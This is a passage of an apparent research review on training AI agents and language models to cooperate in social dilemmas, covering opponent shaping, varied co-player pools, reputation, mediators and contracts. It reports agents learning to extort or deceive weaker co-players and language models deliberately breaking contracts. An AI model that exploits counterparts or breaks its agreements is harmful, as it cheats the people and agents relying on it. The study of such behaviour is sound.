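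The models' average of 109.8 in Split No-Comm is 86% of what full cooperation would earn, but two defectors would already earn 65%. Relative to that baseline, the models got about 61% of the possible gain from cooperating, and 63% in Trust-and-Split. These averages cover eight seeds, of which six learned to cooperate and two ended in greedy play. If those two earned the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 93% of the full-cooperation payoff in both games.

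The failures seem to have been at least partly technical. In the bad runs, the probabilities the software used for training drifted away from those it used to generate text, and the model stopped following the required format. Olmo3, a model from another family, did worse. All three of its runs collapsed into malformed output after about 400 steps, but Piche and colleagues had kept the settings they chose for Qwen.

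They also removed parts of the method one at a time, with three seeds each. Without older versions of the models as co-players, Advantage Alignment produced greedy models in Split No-Comm, but the models still cooperated in the other two games. Adding these co-players to ordinary training had not been enough to produce cooperation. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the bargaining games, where it's harder to tell what counts as cooperating.

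In another test, the trained models were frozen and a new model learned against them through ordinary selfish training. A learner trained this way against GPT-OSS-120B had learned to lie and exploit it. Against the Advantage Alignment models, the new learner cooperated because that earned it more reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich had found the same with their hand-built agent in Coins, but the Advantage Alignment models had learned their strategy, and their game was played partly in plain English.

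During training, the method needs the co-player's rewards as well as the agent's own. A developer who trains a model against copies of itself has both. The finished model doesn't need the co-player's rewards, so it can play against another firm's agent.

### The same idea used for exploitation

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted M-FOS to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. They trained pairs of agents based on the small model gemma-2-2b-it. In each trial, the pair plays five games of 20 rounds. The co-player, a naive learner, updates after every game. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff over all five games. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of each outcome in the trial, which lets it track how the co-player is changing.

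With payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, two naive learners ended up earning 1 each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 and its co-player earned 0.10. The co-player cooperated in almost every round while the shaper almost always defected. The co-player could have earned about ten times as much by defecting too.

Training followed a pattern much like that of M-FOS. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. One likely reason the co-player didn't recover is that a learner that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it gets little evidence that defecting earns a higher reward.

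The result held for co-players that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The extra information in the shaper's prompt doesn't explain it, because a naive learner given a similar count for the current game still ended in mutual defection. But Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's learning settings from one co-player to the next, while the co-players all used the same settings. That adjustment might not be possible when a shaper faces an unknown learner in the real world.

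They then tried to use the method to benefit both players. They raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the co-player's payoffs alone. The shaper then no longer gained by defecting on a cooperator, but the co-player still did. All runs ended in mutual cooperation, with the shaper earning 5.88 and its co-player 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs didn't work, because the shaper then did best by cooperating while the co-player defected. In a stag hunt, where the players' interests coincide, the method worked without any change to the shaper's payoffs. Each player earned 3.96, compared with 1.30 when both were naive learners.

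### Is this training for cooperation?

The experiments use different payoffs, but these can be rescaled so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 100.

| | Agent | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **LOLA with a copy** | 96 | 96 |
| **M-FOS with a copy** | 99 | 99 |
| **Advantage Alignment with a copy (Split No-Comm)** | 61 | 61 |
| **LOLA with a naive learner** | 72 | 46 |
| **Threefold extortion of a full cooperator** | 136 | 45 |
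| **Advantage Alignment with a cooperator (Split No-Comm)** | 114 | 45 |
| **M-FOS with a naive learner** | 149 | −14 |
| **ShapeLLM with a naive learner** | 148 | −45 |

In these experiments, agents cooperate with their equals but take more than their share from co-players that won't retaliate. One would expect this from a selfish reward, which gives them no reason to treat such co-players fairly. Models trained with Advantage Alignment did this too, scoring 134 against an unconditional cooperator in Split No-Comm, where fair play would have given each side 127.5.

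The case for calling this training for cooperation is that selfish developers would use it. Foerster and colleagues' results give each of two rival developers a reason to switch to LOLA, and once both have switched, their agents cooperate. But M-FOS weakens this argument because it beat LOLA by planning further ahead. A developer may therefore do best by building a stronger shaper than its rival's, which would make evenly matched agents rare. For example, a large firm's agent that deals with millions of customers' assistants would have far more data on how they learn than any one assistant would have on the firm's agent.

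The harm to the weaker side varies widely. A naive learner did better against LOLA than against another naive learner, and even the victim of threefold extortion does better than under mutual defection. Only M-FOS and ShapeLLM pushed their co-players' payoffs below zero. Both optimise over many of the co-player's learning steps, which lets them profit from the delay before it adapts. Advantage Alignment responds only to what has happened within the current game, which seems safer, although nobody has compared the methods on the same games and models.

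Opponent shaping trains an agent to influence how others learn, so a developer who wants cooperation has to add something to it. The shaper in Garcia Segura and colleagues' cooperative version needed a higher reward for mutual cooperation, and M-FOS needed a training schedule that ended with games against copies of itself. The developer also has to test whether the agent exploits others and whether others can exploit it. Games against copies can't reveal either problem, and games against defectors show only whether the agent can be exploited. To see whether it exploits others, the developer can play it against an unconditional cooperator or a weaker learner.

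The people on the other side can partly protect themselves by not letting their agents update on data from dealings with strangers. This blocks the kind of steering ShapeLLM does, but not all extortion. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) finds that agents that adapt during a single game, without changing their weights, can also be extorted. It also finds that two extortioners that train against each other push each other towards cooperation.

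## Training against a varied pool of co-players

Two studies by a team at Google found that agents which learn to extort others can then train each other to cooperate. The first used a special learning rule, and the second used ordinary reinforcement learning with a varied set of co-players.

### Fast and slow learners

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) describes two kinds of agent trained on a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Naive learners update their policies after every batch of games. Learning-aware agents update less often and remember many games in a row, so they can learn how their moves change a naive learner's policy.

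M-FOS works similarly, but Meulemans and colleagues argue that it gives too much weight to the current game. Suppose a naive learner updates on 100 games at once. A move in one game has only about a hundredth of the influence on that update, but the update affects all 100 games that follow. Their rule therefore gives the rest of the current game a hundredth of its usual weight and adds the average reward from the later games. When they trained the same neural network with the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting.

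With the new rule, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even if they began by always defecting. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they began to cooperate. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation without these separate stages, but a group of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. With no fast learners to observe, they couldn't discover that rewarding cooperation changes a co-player's behavior.

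The same reasoning may explain why LOLA agents cooperate with each other. A LOLA agent starts its prediction from the co-player's real policy, so if it looks only a step or two ahead, the predicted co-player still resembles another LOLA agent. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA agents look many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

Wolfe and Plotkin found that a mix of learning speeds also helped cooperation in their population, even though no agent tried to influence another. They prove that cooperation can't recover after a disturbance if all the agents learn at the same speed.

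### Why two extortioners can end up cooperating

Training leads two extortioners to cooperate even though they earn nothing from each other at first. Wolfe and Plotkin's equations help explain why. If a player cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after defection, its responsiveness, r, is p − q. An agent in their model gains by cooperating more whenever its co-player's r is above the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, which is 1/2 with the payoffs above.

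A threefold extortioner has p = 5/7 and q = 0. Against someone who always cooperates, it earns 9/7 a round and the cooperator earns 3/7. Its r is 5/7. Extortion works only if r is above 1/2, because the victim has to gain by cooperating.

When two of these extortioners meet, each is therefore also in the victim's position. If they learn at the same speed, p rises in the equations in proportion to q, and q rises in proportion to 1 − p. At first only q rises, so each starts to forgive defections. Then p rises as well. Because (1 − p)² + q² stays constant, (p, q) moves along a quarter-circle from p = 5/7, q = 0 to p = 1, q = 2/7. At that point both play a form of generous tit-for-tat and earn 1 a round.

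This doesn't work for every pair. If both agents start by demanding more than about 4.6 times the other's gain, r falls to 1/2 and learning stalls, with them cooperating at most half the time. If r starts below 1/2, as it does for most untrained agents, the same equations lead to mutual defection.

### A pool without labels

Meulemans and colleagues had to build fast and slow learners separately. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, by Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (February 2026), removes this distinction. An agent that adapts to its co-player during a game is a fast learner, even if its weights stay fixed, and it is also a slow learner because training changes its weights between games.

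Each agent is a small neural network that reads the full record of the current game. Each game lasts 100 rounds and has the same payoffs as before. The agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy is a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent has to work out from the moves alone which kind of co-player it faces.

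The fixed strategies don't generally encourage cooperation. If they responded only to the agent's last move, about one in eight would have an r above 1/2, and the agent would do best to cooperate with those and defect against the rest.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard form of independent learning. The other, which they call Predictive Policy Improvement, works as follows:

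1. A model learns to predict the next move, observation and reward from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.
2. Before each move in a new game, the agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds, including its own later moves. This gives an estimate Q̂(x, a) of the reward from taking action a after the record of play x.
3. The agent picks its action with probability

   π(a | x) = p(a | x) · exp(βQ̂(x, a)) / Z,

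   where p(a | x) is how likely the model thinks the agent is to take that action, β sets how much the estimated reward matters, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
4. After 20,000 games, a fresh model trains on all the games so far, and the cycle repeats, for 30 rounds of training in total.

The agent does what it would have expected itself to do, but shifts towards whichever action it estimates will earn more points. The shift is small because β is only 0.01. If the model gives cooperation a 50% chance and estimates that cooperating would earn 10 points more than defecting, the agent cooperates with probability 52.5%. The next model learns from games that include this shift, so small changes can build up.

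With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other in experiments with ten random seeds. Predictive Policy Improvement builds on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework in which an agent's model predicts the agent's own actions along with everything else. Such an agent might cooperate because it treats its own move as evidence of what a similar co-player will do. A2C has no such model, so its success shows that cooperation doesn't depend on one.

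Weis and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their new algorithm has stable points where each model predicts play as well as it can. The proof doesn't show that agents cooperate at these points. An agent that never cooperates gets no evidence about what would happen if it did, so its model can be wrong about that and still predict actual play perfectly.

### From adaptation to cooperation

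To find out why the mixed pool works, Weis and colleagues tested each part of their explanation separately.

They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. When it then played against specific strategies, it quickly identified each one and settled on the best reply within a single game. It had learned to adapt because no single way of playing does well against every strategy in the training pool.

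They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by playing so that the frozen agent's best reply was to cooperate more. When trained with Predictive Policy Improvement, the new agent earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point it would get from full mutual cooperation. The agent trained with A2C earned about 1.25, but its play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated way to exploit the frozen agent's mistakes rather than extorting it.

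Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each agent's attempts at extortion made the other cooperate more during a game, and training then reinforced this cooperation. The agents using Predictive Policy Improvement ended up cooperating. The A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later fell back into mutual defection.

In the mixed pool, games against fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable, and so open to extortion, while games against other learning agents turn extortion into cooperation. The agents' behavior early in training fits this account. They tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on, but they mostly defected against fixed strategies that didn't behave like tit-for-tat.

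The evidence for the last link is weaker for A2C, since A2C extortioners didn't reliably stay cooperative when they played only each other. They cooperated more reliably in the full pool, perhaps because the fixed strategies kept them adapting. But Weis and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each A2C experiment, so the settings may explain part of the difference.

### What happens without variety or with labels

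Weis and colleagues then removed two features of the set-up, one at a time. In one test, the agents trained only against another learner. In the other, they still trained against the mixed pool but were told at the start of each game whom they were facing. They received the co-player's five probabilities if it was a fixed strategy, or a row of zeros if it was another learner. Each change led to mutual defection with both algorithms.

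Labels plausibly have this effect because an agent that already knows a fixed strategy's probabilities can find the best reply without watching how it plays. The row of zeros also identifies other learners, so the agent can learn to treat them separately, and half of its training becomes ordinary independent learning. Without labels, the agent has to start every game by testing its co-player, and it brings that habit to its games with other learners.

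The tests leave some doubt about the exact cause. For Predictive Policy Improvement, the test that removed the fixed strategies also replaced the first model's training games with random moves. The labels also revealed a co-player's whole strategy, far more than a name would.

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, gave each of 32 learning agents an identifying number and let the agents choose their partners. When agents could see only a partner's last move, also showing them the partner's number reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. When they could see the last five or ten moves, showing the number made no significant difference. Son and colleagues think the numbers helped defectors find unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliate.

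Their study also suggests that variety alone may not promote cooperation. When agents met neighbours at random instead of choosing partners, those with more neighbours tended to defect more. But all the neighbours were learners, and each agent saw only one past move, so it had little chance to work out a co-player's strategy. The random strategies in Weis and colleagues' pool stay the same for 100 rounds, which gives an agent time and a reason to adapt.

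### How far the result reaches

The networks in these experiments have well under a million parameters, and they played only one two-player game. Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds as a stand-in for an endless game, reasoning that networks this small wouldn't treat the two differently. A more capable agent might learn to defect near the end, and backward induction could then undo cooperation in earlier rounds.

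Such a pool would also be hard to build for most real tasks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, drawing five random numbers for each co-player produces a wide variety of sensible and foolish ones. There is no similarly simple way to generate co-players for a negotiation in English, where random messages would mostly be nonsense. A developer would have to choose the co-players, and the agent might learn to adapt only to the kinds the developer had thought of.

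Even where the method works, it doesn't make an agent fair, because training rewards the agent for playing the best reply to each fixed strategy. The best reply to a strategy that always cooperates is to defect in every round.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the method should suit large language models, which already adapt to what they read and have trained on varied material. The nearest evidence from language models doesn't test this directly. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper exploited a model that was learning between games rather than adjusting during one. Piche and colleagues' ordinary training still produced greedy agents when the co-players included older versions of the model, but those versions were probably much less varied than random strategies. Liu and colleagues did find that longer visible histories were harmful, which suggests that being able to read a long record isn't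 enough.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) instead examines whether ready-made reasoning models need special training at all. It argues that agents which update their beliefs from past play, and gradually learn to give the best reply, will reach equilibrium behavior. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however, so this does not guarantee cooperation. The experiments use Qwen 3.5-27B, a model far larger than Weis and colleagues' networks, in five repeated games against copies of itself.

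VentureBeat reported that the Google team had trained "an LLM agent" and described the approach as a blueprint for businesses that use many agents, but the agents in the experiments were small networks that chose between two moves and used no language. Meulemans, who also worked on the second study, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same results with standard algorithms such as GRPO by using co-players with different prompts, training or policies. That is a reasonable proposal, but the experiments used neither GRPO nor co-players of that kind.

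VentureBeat illustrates the problem with two pricing algorithms "locked in a destructive race to the bottom". Training those algorithms to cooperate would raise prices for their customers.

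## Changing the game: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

The remedies so far change an agent's memory, reward, way of learning or training partners, and they help only if developers choose to use them. Another approach leaves agents selfish and changes the rules of the game so that cooperating is in their own interest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four such changes, called cooperation mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. None of them takes away a player's original moves or adds points from outside the game.

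Their Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so in a single round both players should defect.

### The four mechanisms in one game

**Repetition** lets the victim of a defection retaliate, which is called direct reciprocity. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability δ is at least 1/2.

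**Reputation** can deter defection in a similar way when partners change every round. The victim may never meet the defector again, but later partners can see the defector's record and refuse to cooperate, which is called indirect reciprocity. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 1 point once, and loses 1 point in every later round if all its later partners defect. The threshold for δ is therefore 1/2 again.

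Reputation can fail to deter defection when the record shows too little. Suppose players can see only whether a partner has defected before, and everyone defects against anyone who has. When a player with a clean record meets a known defector, defecting earns it 1 point instead of 0 but spoils its own record, which loses it 4 points on average over later rounds if δ is 0.8. It does better to cooperate, so the threat of punishment is not credible. If the record also includes the records of the partner's earlier partners, players can tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection.

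*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) tested this distinction on 500 Q-learners, randomly paired for single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each learner saw only its own reputation and its partner's, both of which could be good or bad. A central rule, called a social norm, updated the reputations after every game. The table shows the reputation a player gets for each move under four norms.

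| Norm | Cooperates with a good partner | Defects on a good partner | Cooperates with a bad partner | Defects on a bad partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern judging** | good | bad | bad | good | cooperation |
| **Simple standing** | good | bad | good | good | cooperation |
| **Image scoring** | good | bad | good | bad | defection |
| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad | defection |

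The two norms that worked, stern judging and simple standing, were the only ones that let a player punish a bad partner without losing its own good reputation. Even under these norms, cooperation became dominant only after enough agents had learned to treat good and bad partners differently. Stern judging needed fewer such agents than simple standing. The learning algorithm also affected the results, which may be why earlier studies of reputation among learning agents reached more pessimistic conclusions.

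**Mediation** adds a third party that can move on a player's behalf. The mediator publishes its plan in advance. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. Delegating becomes a third move:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
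| **Player 1 delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating to the mediator never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player also delegates. The mediator has to defect on behalf of a lone delegator. If it always cooperated, a player could earn 3 points by staying out and defecting.

**A contract** changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose both players agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 1.5 points:

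| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the dominant move. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1.5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 1. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation dominant. Both players have a reason to sign the contract because they get 2 points each with it and 1 each without it.

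### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem for all four mechanisms. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, then under mediation, contracts, repetition or the fuller kind of reputation, the players can reach the preferred outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, where every threat is worth carrying out. With the simpler kind of reputation, the result is only an ordinary Nash equilibrium, where threats can be empty. Repetition and both kinds of reputation also require a high enough δ. The proofs adapt grim trigger. In the adapted version, everyone follows the better plan until someone departs from it, and then all players return to the original equilibrium.

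The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that players will reach it. Two players who always defect and refuse any contract are still in equilibrium under every mechanism. In the mediator's table, for example, a player whose opponent always defects gets 1 point whether it defects or delegates.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) prove a stronger result for contracts in *Get It in Writing*, an early version of a 2024 article by Haupt and colleagues. If one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group its highest possible total payoff. But the proposer can keep all the gains. In the game above, it could add a signing fee of just under 1 point, leaving the other player with slightly more than the 1 point it gets by refusing, and the proposer with almost 3. The guarantee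 no longer holds if several players can make proposals, though that might seem fairer.

### Agents that learn to use mediators and contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues also tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight reinforcement learners. The researchers fixed the form of each contract and the agents chose the amount. In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, an agent could offer a payment for each piece of waste removed. A promise to clean without payment would not work, because no selfish agent would agree to it.

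In another game, an ambulance approaches a merge behind a line of slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step it is delayed, while each car loses only 1. The cars have no reason to let it through under the original payoffs, so an agreement that covers only how they drive can't benefit everyone. The ambulance can solve this by giving points to cars that stay behind it.

Standard training led agents to full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but failed in Clean Up with four or eight agents. Early in training, an agent can't judge a proposed contract because it can't yet predict how everyone will behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. Agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts, then kept their way of playing fixed while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. Groups trained this way did better than selfish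 learners without contracts in nearly every setting. They also did better than agents that could voluntarily reward each other, since a selfish agent has no reason to give a reward once the other has already helped.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside the agents it served. When the mediator was trained only to maximise the total reward of the agents that delegated to it, some agents refused to delegate, in some cases so that they could exploit those that did.

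A mediator that maximizes its clients' payoffs can give players a reason not to become clients. In a public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2, everyone gets 2 if all contribute. If one player stays out, the mediator will still contribute for the other three, because they get 1.5 each that way and only 1 if they all stop. The outsider then gets 2.5. To keep everyone in, the mediator has to threaten to stop contributing if anyone stays out, even though its clients would then get less. Ivanov and colleagues added constraints to the mediator's training that gave agents a reason to delegate. The mediator also had more influence when agents had to delegate for several steps at a time.

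Carrying out such threats lowers payoffs if some players stay out anyway. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a mediator that only makes changes that leave none of its clients worse off. This mediator raised total payoffs considerably in the paper's experiments.

### Testing the mechanisms on language models

A language model can read the rules of any mechanism, so the same model can play under all of them. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma and a trust game in which both players move at once. The researchers tried every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They told each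 model to maximize its own points and labeled the moves A0, A1 and so on to avoid familiar names.

In the repetition and reputation games, models saw the last three rounds and knew there was an 80% chance of another round. In the mediation and contract games, each model proposed a mediator or contract. The models then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the winner became part of the game. Finally, each model decided whether to delegate to the mediator or, in the contract game, whether to sign the contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.

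The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models recovered, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulated selection among the models.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
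| **Reputation, including partners' partners** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | not measured |
| **Reputation, partner's own record only** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | not measured |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. They were following their instructions, since defection earns the most points in a single round. With a mechanism, the models' explanations still mostly cited their own payoff, so they seem to have cooperated for selfish reasons, as the approach intends.

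The ranking of mechanisms depends on the game. Repetition, mediation and contracts did about equally well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game. Much of the overall lead for contracts comes from the public goods game, where it's hard to punish one free rider without hurting everyone else.

Contracts also require only one player to write a good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. Once such a contract is in force, a model only has to pick the move with the higher payoff. Mediators were harder for the weaker models to use, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

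Models differed widely in how much they gained from contracts. Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, which is possible because contracts move points between players, while Claude earned 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts.

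### Selection for the best-scoring models

Users might drop a model that earns little and switch to one that earns more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory:

1. All six models start with an equal share of the population.
2. Each model's score is its average payoff against the current mix of models, taken from the games already played.
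3. Each share is multiplied by e^(0.1 × score), and all the shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat 1,000 times.

If two models have equal shares of the population and one scores a point more than the other, their shares become 52.5% and 47.5% after one step. If the one-point gap persisted for 50 steps, the higher-scoring model's share would be more than 99%.

Without a mechanism, selection removes the remaining cooperators, and the recovered gain falls from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the recovered gain rises to 99% or more, because selection reduces the share of models that use the mechanism badly. A model that relies on weak partners for its score can also lose out. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-best score at the start and the second-worst at the end.

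This is encouraging, because one would otherwise expect market pressure to favour defectors. But the models never change during the simulation. It shows that cooperators beat defectors in this group of six, but doesn't test them against an agent trained specifically to find loopholes in a mediator's plan or a contract, which Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work. They also couldn't run the simulation for reputation, where a model's payoff depends on the whole population rather than a single pairing.

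### Why reputation did worst

In theory, reputation can sustain cooperation as well as the other mechanisms can, but several things went wrong in practice. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before any model had a record, every model except the two Geminis defected 50% to 100% of the time. These defections went on their records, and models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round.

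Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Under reputation, their explanations never mentioned reciprocity, and 58% mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions. People seem to behave differently. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that people give more under indirect than direct reciprocity.

It's less clear that information about partners' partners does harm. The fuller record did worse on average, perhaps because the model receives it as a long, nested list of games. But Tewolde and colleagues also ran the Prisoner's Dilemma with five combinations of record length and continuation probability, and the fuller record did better in two of them. Records of two rounds worked better than records of three or four, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that long histories often reduce cooperation.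 It's more puzzling that reputation worked better when another round was less likely, since a good reputation should matter less when fewer rounds are expected.

### Enforcement

In *CoopEval*, the software carries out every contract and mediator's plan automatically, but real agents may be able to break their agreements. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when they can break them. It used Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. These are newer than the six models in *CoopEval*, all of which developers have since superseded.

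Two agents, a caterer and a customer, negotiate a contract in plain English and then have 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries to carry it out. Ingredient prices change, food can spoil, and nobody enforces the contract. To test how models carry out a contract separately from how they negotiate one, Sajja and colleagues gave them ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that kept its side as long as the models kept theirs. The researchers told the models only to maximise their own utility.

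The models broke contracts with this cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. By then the caterer had nothing left to withhold in return, just as a player cannot punish a defection in the last round of a repeated game of known length. As caterers, the models broke between 16% and 42% of contracts, compared with 3% for a program designed to comply. An analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the caterers'. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce the rate of breaches.

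Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 3% and 13%, but it also cut their earnings. Caterers given both instructions earned much less than the compliant program. A firm whose agent profits from breaking contracts therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, and Sajja and colleagues conclude that dependable contracts will need real institutional incentives.

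*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared enforced contracts with plain promises. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, but each has chips to pay for only one of the colors, so they often need to pay for each other's moves. Without a contract, the six models tested broke an average of 32% of their promises to pay, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. When the agents could negotiate a contract that software then carried out, their combined score rose from 77% of the maximum to 89%. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's score rose by 68%, while the other's did not change significantly.

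Contracts in ordinary language did less well than contracts in code. A separate model read the agents' negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered it. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with one in code. The ordinary-language agreements covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but that was often not quite enough to finish. The agents also made fewer extra trades and tended to assume the contract had already settled everything.

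One weakness of code is that its writers have to foresee what might happen. In the catering game, the models rarely included clauses for bad luck unless prompted. A fine for defecting also works only if someone can establish who defected. The customer can't see the caterer's stock, so it can't tell whether the caterer was unable to deliver or chose not to.

### Identity, trust and payment

Reputation, repetition and contracts require agents to have lasting identities. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and end AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to protect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent that defects and then takes a new name every round earns 3 points a round if others trust newcomers, compared with 2 for an honest agent. Removing the temptation would require a penalty of more than 1 point for each new name. The models in *CoopEval* would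 be vulnerable to this trick, since they treated strangers better than partners that had just cooperated.

Reputation systems also need someone to keep records. Chiva Gil's learners relied on a central system that observed every move correctly. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested language models instead gossip about each other through public messages, which can sustain cooperation between agents that won't meet again. But *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis showing that well-known reputation norms can become unstable when each observer has private and imperfect information. One agent may then see a move as justified punishment while another sees it as betrayal.

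A mediator doesn't require payments, but players must be able to trust it to know who has delegated to it, follow its published plan and refuse any player who offers it a better deal. It also makes its clients' decisions for them, which competing firms may be reluctant to allow.

Contracts leave decisions with the players, but they require something the players can transfer to each other and value about equally. Money usually works between firms, but some things may be worth much less to others than to their owner. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item to which its owner is emotionally attached. To pay a fine, an agent also needs the funds and its user's permission.

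The same mechanisms can enforce harmful cooperation just as well. In the two-price version of Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller gains 3 by undercutting a high-priced rival and 10 by matching a rival's low price. A contract that made the undercutting seller pay its rival more than 10 would make the monopoly price the dominant choice for both. Courts in most countries would refuse to enforce such a contract, but software that transfers the money automatically would not need a court.

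## Cooperation between agents that can read or resemble each other

Mediators and contracts can make cooperation rational in a single round, but someone has to run the mediator or enforce the contract. Software agents have two other options that people mostly lack. An agent can read its co-player's source code before it moves, or it may know that its co-player runs on the same model and will probably make the same choice.

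### Programs that read each other

Suppose two players each submit a computer program to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player could earn more by submitting a different program.

CliqueBot is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives it that name and traces the idea to two papers from the 1980s. With the standard payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), two CliqueBots earn 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

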